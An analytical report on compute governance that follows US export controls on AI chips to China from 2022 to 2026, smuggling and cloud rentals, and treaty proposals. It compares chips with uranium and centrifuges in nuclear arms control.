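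The bill was still pending in late November 2026, and several lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Without waiting for the bill, Nvidia had already said that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, and would visit customers after delivery to check that chips were where they should be. The tool covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 1% of the 10 million in Shavit's calculation.

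These measures are a partial counterpart to nuclear accountancy and inspection, run by the seller. They can show that a chip has gone missing or crossed a border, but not what it computes or for whom, and they can't switch it off. They would not detect a Chinese company renting time on chips in Malaysia, because the chips are where they should be. Congress was considering a separate bill on such rentals. Foster planned to propose a further measure in 2027, a licence that each advanced chip would have to verify before connecting.

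### What remains on paper

No government has adopted anything like Shavit's logs and transcripts, and no international body inspects AI chips, but official interest has grown. The scientific advisers of the United Nations wrote in a 2025 brief that computing power was one of the most promising areas for verifying what leading AI developers do, either by controlling the movement of chips or by changing their design. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says it is cautiously optimistic, but doubts that tools built by industry will be as secure as states demand in arms control.

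Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. GPT-3's run would fall in the monitored range. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit.

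Member states would use sales records, power data, whistleblowers and inspections to find existing chips, and would track new ones from the fab. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because the tamper-resistant devices that might replace inspectors still have to be developed.

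The limit of 16 chips mostly closes the gap left by not counting small clusters. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would pass the lower threshold in about 18 days, so a small group could break the monitoring rule with hardware it legally owned, but reaching the upper threshold would take about five years. Better methods would let such a group achieve more within either limit, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on AI algorithms. Algorithms are the hardest input to control, and they propose to police this research with interviews and whistleblowers. They think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not exist.

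## The October 2022 US chip controls as a test

No government has put such a treaty into force, but on 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued rules meant to deny China the best AI chips and the means to make them. Researchers had argued for several years that chips were excludable, and the rules were the first large test of that claim.

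### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, since its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992. The Bureau would normally refuse the licence, so the requirement worked as a ban.

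In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published in October 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen, who co-wrote the 2017 Belfer Center study, explained why the controls covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Fast links matter when thousands of chips train one model but matter little in a games console, so China could still buy consoles.

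The rules also covered foreign chips made with American software or equipment, which meant practically all advanced chips. A separate provision restricted sales for any Chinese supercomputer that could perform 100 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet, a threshold that about 5,100 A100s would meet.

According to Allen, the controls on manufacturing equipment cover equipment for making processors with modern three-dimensional transistors at 16 nm or below, working memory at 18 nm or below, and storage chips with 128 layers or more. Khan and Flynn had proposed controlling lithography equipment for making chips at 45 nm and below.

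The remaining part restricted what people could do. American law already restricted work by "US persons" on nuclear explosives and missiles, but generally only when they knew what their work was for. BIS argued that China mixed its civilian and military industries so thoroughly that nobody could tell. US persons therefore needed a licence to help a Chinese fab make advanced chips even if they did not know who would use the chips.

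Allen described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". He expected the government to hold the limits constant while the world's chips improved, so that China would fall further behind each year. He disagreed with Flynn, who thought the 2015 ban on Intel's Xeon processors had helped Chinese chip designers. Allen reported that a Chinese military university had kept building supercomputers with banned Xeons bought through shell companies. On his account, a ban on military customers alone could not work, and Washington had given up trying to separate them from other customers.

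### What earlier studies had led readers to expect

CSET's cost comparisons implied that losing advanced chips would be expensive for China but would not stop it, and Khan had predicted that China would depend on foreign equipment until about 2029. Flynn and Anderljung had warned that restricting chips would push China to build its own industry. That December, CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked whether the government had wasted future leverage by acting when it did.

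Allen agreed that the objection held for a ban on chips alone, because Chinese companies would give Chinese designers the money they had spent on Nvidia's products. He thought the equipment controls answered it, because those designers would have nowhere to get advanced chips made. But he saw gaps in the controls, because Chinese-owned data centres abroad could still buy the chips and smuggle some into China, BIS had too few staff, and America's allies had not yet joined.

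### Chips made to fit under the limits

Nvidia got around the rule in about a month. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with slower links between chips, and in 2023 it sold Chinese customers the H800, a similar version of the newer H100. Neither needed a licence, because the rule required one only for chips that reached both limits.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed and added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The lowest tier of the new limits covered data-centre chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9.

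| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
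| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted until the reversal of December 2025 |

The H20 was a poor chip for training but a good one for running models, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 read its memory faster than the H100 did, but the score did not include memory speed. A uranium supplier, by contrast, cannot redesign its product to work nearly as well below an enrichment limit.

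### DeepSeek and the H800

The A800 and H800 were on sale for about a year, but in December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. By the usual rule of thumb, the run used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times GPT-3's training compute. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

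If DeepSeek's account is true, the limits of 2022 were badly drawn, because the company trained V3 on chips that were legal to sell to China when the rule was new. Many commentators went further and took V3, and the R1 model that DeepSeek built on it a month later, as proof that the controls had failed. The chips' slower links were still a handicap, and DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores to manage communication. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money had never been its problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were.

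Outsiders have disputed what hardware DeepSeek had. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company and its parent had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, mostly H800s and H20s but also some H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate, and a technique that a research group published in November 2026 cannot show whether it is correct.

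That technique works because developers fill a model with random numbers before training. The numbers depend on how a chip divides the job among its cores, and traces of them survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a search for the hardware that would reproduce those traces. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, the researchers tried it on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware and got the right answer every time. V3 matches the Hopper generation, as expected, but the technique can't distinguish between the H800, H100 and H200 because they all leave the same pattern.

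Six models that Chinese companies released from April 2026 onward, including DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, carry a pattern that matches Blackwell, the next generation of chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell data-centre chips to go to China. The researchers estimate that training each of the largest of these models took thousands of Blackwell chips two to three months, though The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that they have little confidence in their chip counts. They also acknowledge that the pattern shows only which kind of chip created the initial weights, and they infer that the same kind did the training. The pattern does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law.

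### Smuggling and rented access

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates depend on the method. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked mainly from public reports of particular deals and resellers and had to judge how much had gone unreported. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips that entered China in three months of 2025. Prosecutors' figures are the firmest and the lowest. In December 2025 the Justice Department described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

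Even the median would be enough chips for a very large training run. But smugglers deliver in small lots to many buyers, who get no warranty or technical support from Nvidia.

Renting was easier, and for years it seemed to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after sales to China were restricted. Data centres there bought the chips and sold computing time to Chinese companies. The Wall Street Journal reported one installation of 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, costing more than $2.5 billion. Renting could plausibly explain the Blackwell patterns without any smuggling.

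BIS mostly closed this route in November 2026. Operators anywhere in the world now need a licence to give a company headquartered in China access to chips whose performance scores total more than 12 million. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is generous by 2024 standards, since 750 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in a little over four months.

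BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals. That claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that providing computing capacity was not an export. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in revenue in a year, which gives some idea of the scale of the business. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect because other customers were waiting for the chips.

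### Chip production at Huawei and SMIC

In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made in China. This shocked many people in Washington, but Khan and colleagues had written in 2021 that immersion scanners, which SMIC already owned, could reach 7 nm. The analysis firm TechInsights had also found a simpler 7 nm chip from SMIC in July 2022, before the controls. Chinese fabs also stockpiled equipment while they could. Allen noticed that in 2022 they were buying far more than they needed, and China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024.

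AI chips are larger than phone processors and harder to make in quantity. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Some of Huawei's earlier supply came from Taiwan. CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million Ascend processor dies for companies acting on Huawei's behalf. Ascend sales in those years are therefore an imperfect measure of China's progress, because they partly reflect Taiwanese production.

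Khan's forecast about equipment still holds. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. It also reported that the government hoped to have chips from the machine by 2028.

### American reversals in 2025 and 2026

The United States kept changing the controls that were being tested. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200's performance score is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the 2022 limit.

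BIS issued the rule for these sales in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on sales to China and Macau of half the quantity Nvidia shipped to American customers.

On 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, notes that he was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland. By then the obstacle was largely the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors. In August it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally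 reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter, according to two unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be only $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, and Kessler's testimony implies that hardly any had arrived before mid-July. Either the count is too high or Nvidia had not recorded most of those chips as sales in that quarter.

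On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China, but she gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule on rented chips took effect two days later. The rule also formally repealed the January 2025 export rule and required licences for advanced chips sent to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

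### Slow success, or help for a rival

One reading of these events is that the controls worked, slowly and unevenly. Chinese developers had to use weaker chips, rent abroad or pay smugglers. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The Blackwell patterns also fit this reading, because developers with strong political reasons to use Chinese chips would presumably have done so if those chips were as good for training.

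The price is weaker evidence than it looks, because Beijing was also restricting the supply. Better evidence against this reading would be a Chinese company training a model close to the best in the world on Chinese-made chips, at a similar cost and with chips to spare. The reading would also be weaker if smuggling and rental had all along given Chinese companies nearly as much computing power as they could afford, because the controls would then have mostly raised their bills. Good Chinese models alone are not enough, because better methods let a developer with fewer chips catch up with older systems.

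On the other reading, the controls sped up the growth of a rival supply chain. Allen cited an estimate that Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022. By August 2026, according to James, Chinese chips dominated that market. The Chinese government has turned away 600,000 good processors, so it evidently thinks it can manage without them, or would rather suffer for a while than depend on them.

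But China was already aiming for self-sufficiency, so the question is how much the controls sped it up. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* puts leading Chinese designers perhaps a year behind Nvidia before the controls, after which they lost access to the best foreign factories. The controls therefore brought those designers customers but left them without their manufacturer. This reading would be weaker if Chinese output stalled for lack of equipment or high-bandwidth memory, or if customers went back to American chips whenever both governments let them. There is some sign of the latter, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that the export rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The most helpful evidence would be figures for yearly Chinese output of AI chips from well before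 2022, adjusted for quality and for parts made abroad, but nobody has published a reliable series.

The controls could both delay China's chipmaking and hasten its independence, because the delay would come first. The delay is better established on the evidence to late 2026. China has fewer advanced chips than its companies want and still cannot match TSMC's scale or quality in making them. It is a guess about the 2030s whether China will reach independence sooner than it would have without the controls, and the reversals of 2025 and 2026 make it harder to say which American policy would be responsible.

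### Control by one state and control by agreement

The October 2022 rules targeted China, a rival, and did not limit the chips American companies could buy or the models they could train. BIS called the chip control unilateral and said it would adopt a multilateral one if an international export-control group agreed on it. Allen's November 2022 article in Time, *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China*, cited the Cold War to argue that controls had to be multilateral to last. Japan and the Netherlands added restrictions on equipment in 2023, which strengthened the supply side, but China was still the target and had strong reason to let its companies evade the rules.

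If China had signed an agreement, its own customs officers would be looking for smugglers. The H200 chips in Hong Kong suggest how much this could matter. Washington had licensed the H200 and Chinese companies wanted it, but Beijing kept nearly all of the chips out, and only small quantities got in through intermediaries. American officials had never kept chips out of China as effectively. The case is an imperfect guide because Beijing was enforcing a policy it had chosen for its own benefit, whereas a government that signs a treaty may still cheat.

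The smuggling and renting of chips in these years are weak evidence about whether an agreement would fail, since the government at the receiving end tolerated most of it. Success would have been equally weak evidence, because the rules never tested whether the United States and China would accept limits on their own companies. The H20 and the H200 do point to a difficulty that export controls and an agreement share, since Washington relaxed its limits twice in a year, during trade talks and under pressure from a company that wanted the sales.

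## How far the comparison between chips and uranium holds

Most early writers on AI governance mentioned nuclear material only in passing. The fullest comparison came in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues included an appendix called "The Compute-Uranium Analogy" in their paper on computing power. They called the analogy imperfect but encouraging. Several of them, including Brundage, Avin, Anderljung and Heim, had taken part in the earlier debate.

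### Chips as centrifuges

The appendix compares chip fabrication to uranium mining, and AI training to enrichment. A model below some level of capability then corresponds to low-enriched uranium, and a model above it to highly enriched uranium. Both production chains are long and expensive, and regulators can measure quality in each, by enrichment level for uranium and by operations per watt for chips.

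Sastry and colleagues correct this comparison in a footnote. Enrichment changes the uranium, but training only uses the chip to process data. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

| Nuclear chain | AI counterpart in the main text | AI counterpart after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium entering the plant | AI chips | Data |
| Centrifuge | None | AI chip |
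| Enrichment plant | None | Data centre |
| Enriched uranium | Trained model | Trained model |

Treating chips as machinery rather than material weakens the case for controlling them. Nuclear inspectors mainly count material, but in AI the material is the data that goes in and the model that comes out. Anyone who has either can copy it, so governments can count only the machinery. Machinery has been the weak part of nuclear control since the simple centrifuge of the 1960s. Advanced AI chips are easier to control than centrifuges only because so few companies can make them, so the case for controlling them rests much more on that supply chain than on any likeness to uranium.

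The correction does make one part of the comparison more exact. FLOP measure a data centre's output much as separative work measures an enrichment plant's, so breakout time has a direct counterpart. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day, so a data centre with 100,000 of them could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, unlike the significant quantity.

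### Radiation and smuggling

Chips are not radioactive. Sastry and colleagues point out that this makes them harder to detect at ports, and that inspectors could not use the many nuclear methods that match radiation to the known properties of uranium and plutonium.

This is a disadvantage, but a modest one. Highly enriched uranium emits only weak radiation, which a smuggler can shield, and a significant quantity of the metal takes up about a litre and a half. By contrast, someone training a leading model in secret has to smuggle tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and supply them all with electricity.

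The best reply comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They point out that engineers can design chips to check their location and shut down if they have been taken to a prohibited country. They think this would require changing only the chip's built-in software, not its hardware. Uranium can't be given such controls, but it emits radiation whether or not its owner cooperates, while an unplugged chip sends no signal. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that these features would only reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver, and they also want more inspectors.

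### Civilian uses

Opponents of strict chip controls mainly point to the chips' civilian uses. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor the power stations without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are a general-purpose technology, so controlling their use means examining the work of hospitals, banks, film studios and anyone else who rents them. Klyman and Piliero similarly argue that a model that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and that nothing in the model separates the two uses.

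The best reply is that the relevant chips are a tiny share of the total. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of chips at 7 nm or below, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They also estimate that renting enough computing power for a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, and the assumptions in their footnote imply more than $500 million. Identity checks on customers spending that much would affect only large companies.

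That answers the objection to limits on the largest training runs, but not the objection to much stricter rules. A treaty that covered small clusters, or restricted what people run on their chips, would affect far more users, and nobody has found a way to identify only the dangerous work while keeping the rest private. Nuclear arms control offers a partial model. Engineers have developed "information barriers", which show an inspector only enough about a warhead to confirm compliance. Sastry and colleagues hope for an AI version that might reveal only whether a computation followed the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could read a data centre's code on site and report only a verdict, an idea they call speculative.

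### Reuse and ageing

The same chip can model the climate in the morning and train a hacking system in the afternoon, with no physical change. Uranium is much less flexible, since reactor fuel must be enriched further before anyone can make a bomb from it. Chips are more like centrifuges, which can produce either fuel or bomb material, but converting centrifuges gives more warning. Physics Today estimated that rebuilding Iran's cascades for high enrichment would take weeks or months, during which inspectors might notice. Switching a data centre to another job takes minutes.

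Designers could restrict what a chip can do. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips, or that need permission to switch from running models to training them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that governments could then export chips with limited networking to countries that would not get ordinary ones. These ideas are promising but mostly untested, and DeepSeek's engineers have already shown with the H800 that they can achieve a lot over slower links.

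Uranium also lasts far longer than chips. Half of any stock of uranium-235 will remain after 700 million years, so a stolen stock stays dangerous indefinitely. Chips wear out, and companies usually replace them with better ones before that happens. Belfield argues that this makes chips hard to stockpile, because a company has to keep buying each new generation to compete with the leaders.

The ageing of chips helps a government that wants to keep its rivals behind, but it does much less to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, because better training methods make old chips more useful. Suppose these methods become three times as efficient each year, and nine-tenths of a hidden stock of chips fail within four years. After four years, the remaining tenth could do about eight times as much useful training as the whole stock could at the start.

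Chips and uranium also differ in how the value of the finished product grows. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is right, but it also counts partly in favor of chip controls. While a state with half the uranium for a bomb has no bomb, a developer with half the chips has a somewhat worse model or waits longer for the same one, so even a chip control with gaps achieves something. However, nobody can say at what point such a control has failed.

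### Counting the suppliers

Chips are most comparable to nuclear technology in how few companies make them. Sastry and colleagues report that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain depend on a single company. Belfield says that many steps have only one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

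When dozens of manufacturers make an item, governments have to work together to keep it from a buyer. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) that refuses an export tells the other members so that they can refuse too. Some manufacturers are in countries outside the group, which are not bound by its rules. King's College London's *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (2016) set out to count those manufacturers. Governments don't need to coordinate refusals in this way for extreme ultraviolet scanners, because ASML is the only company that makes them.

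The supplier counts somewhat exaggerate how concentrated the chip supply chain is compared with the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) cover goods that could make "a major contribution" to a nuclear explosive programme, including industrial products such as machine tools and lasers. Comparing the makers of lasers with the only maker of EUV scanners sets some of the most replaceable goods in the nuclear chain against the least replaceable in the chip chain. Many more companies package ordinary chips than make EUV scanners.

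Supply controls need only one production step that nobody can get around. For the newest chips, that step is EUV lithography, which requires machines that only ASML makes. If Kemp is right that the basic centrifuge has no such step, chip production is the better target for supply controls while ASML's monopoly lasts.

### Proposals that borrow from nuclear control

Belfield borrows the most from nuclear governance. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards, check that countries followed them and help spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would forbid members from exporting large numbers of leading chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards. The treaty already restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment in this way. The agreement would start with a register of chips. Reports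 from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta might be enough for the register at first.

Several critics had dismissed an IAEA for AI because AI is intangible software. Belfield replies that this describes the finished model but not the work of making it. If recent trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 might use tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply. Another objection is that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that tests of new models will produce evidence. This is reasonable, although evidence of danger may also make a government keener to have the technology.

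Membership is the weakest part of the plan. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and probably without China. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so an agreement without China would resemble a suppliers' cartel more than that treaty. The main reward for joining would be access to advanced chips, but in 2026 the Chinese government kept out most of the H200 chips that the United States had licensed. Belfield also concedes that the proposals would be much less compelling if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to spread a run over many sites.

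Hendrycks and colleagues say the goal is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", but they mean this as a security measure against terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Chip sellers would need a licence naming the buyer and any planned resale, and officials would check that worn-out chips were out of use.

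Hendrycks and colleagues' best precedent is the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure nuclear material and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. Neither government wanted terrorists to get them. China might guard its own AI chips for the same reason, without accepting any limit on what it builds. This avoids Belfield's membership problem, but controlling chips is less useful against terrorists, who would probably use a model that somebody else had trained. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose protecting model weights and building safeguards into AI systems, which probably matter more for this purpose.

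The comparison is less convincing when it likens compute to the quantity of fissile material in a bomb, which influences the bomb's yield. The evidence cited is a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its performance on standard tests. But the models trained with the most compute have usually also been the newest, with better methods and data, so the correlation overstates the effect of compute alone.

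### Objections to the nuclear model

AI Frontiers argues that no input to AI can be withheld as effectively as plutonium or enriched uranium. It calls compute the closest candidate, but argues that smugglers have gotten past tight controls, that Chinese companies may eventually copy the leading suppliers, and that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. It favors building on existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that most countries already have.

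This account makes nuclear technology look easier to control than it is. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce because they are hard to make, as advanced chips are, but the article calls them "specialized minerals" and stresses that raw materials are finite and concentrated in a few places. Nuclear suppliers' lead was also temporary, as the spread of centrifuges showed, so the disagreement is about how long a lead in chips will last and what governments should do while it lasts.

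The article also argues that if freely available models slightly behind the leading ones are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states have little reason to collect restricted chips, and controls on chips prevent little that matters. This argument is harder to answer, and the comparison with uranium doesn't help answer it, because nothing freely available is nearly as good as fissile material for making a bomb.

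Some opponents worry more about who would run the controls than about whether they would fail. Governments can restrict uranium without gaining much power over the rest of the economy. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI chips to become the "currency of economic power", and if they are right, an authority that decides who gets chips could use that power to entrench itself. To reduce this risk, Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing from the controls, let courts review decisions, and reconsider the controls at least once a year. These precautions are sensible in a country with independent courts, but they would do little to restrain a government that ignores court rulings.

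Both sides can find support in nuclear history by choosing their examples. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara 2024), a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, calls the debate "sometimes too narrow or overly selective". Writers on AI have discussed arms races and norms at length but neglected reciprocal restraint, in which one rival makes a small concession and invites the other to match it. McNamara also points out that governments own nuclear weapons and keep them locked up, while private companies lead in AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two.

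The charge of selectivity fits Sastry and colleagues when they partly credit nuclear accounting and inspection with preventing nuclear conflict since 1945. Keeping track of uranium may have stopped some countries from getting the bomb, but it does not explain why countries with the bomb did not use it. Sastry and colleagues are more careful about how the system arose. They say it grew over decades, mostly in response to crises, and they want controls on AI to come sooner, before model weights spread.

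Belfield notes that the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not have a model agreement on nuclear inspections until thirteen years later. A limit on training compute would have to be lowered repeatedly to stay useful for that long.
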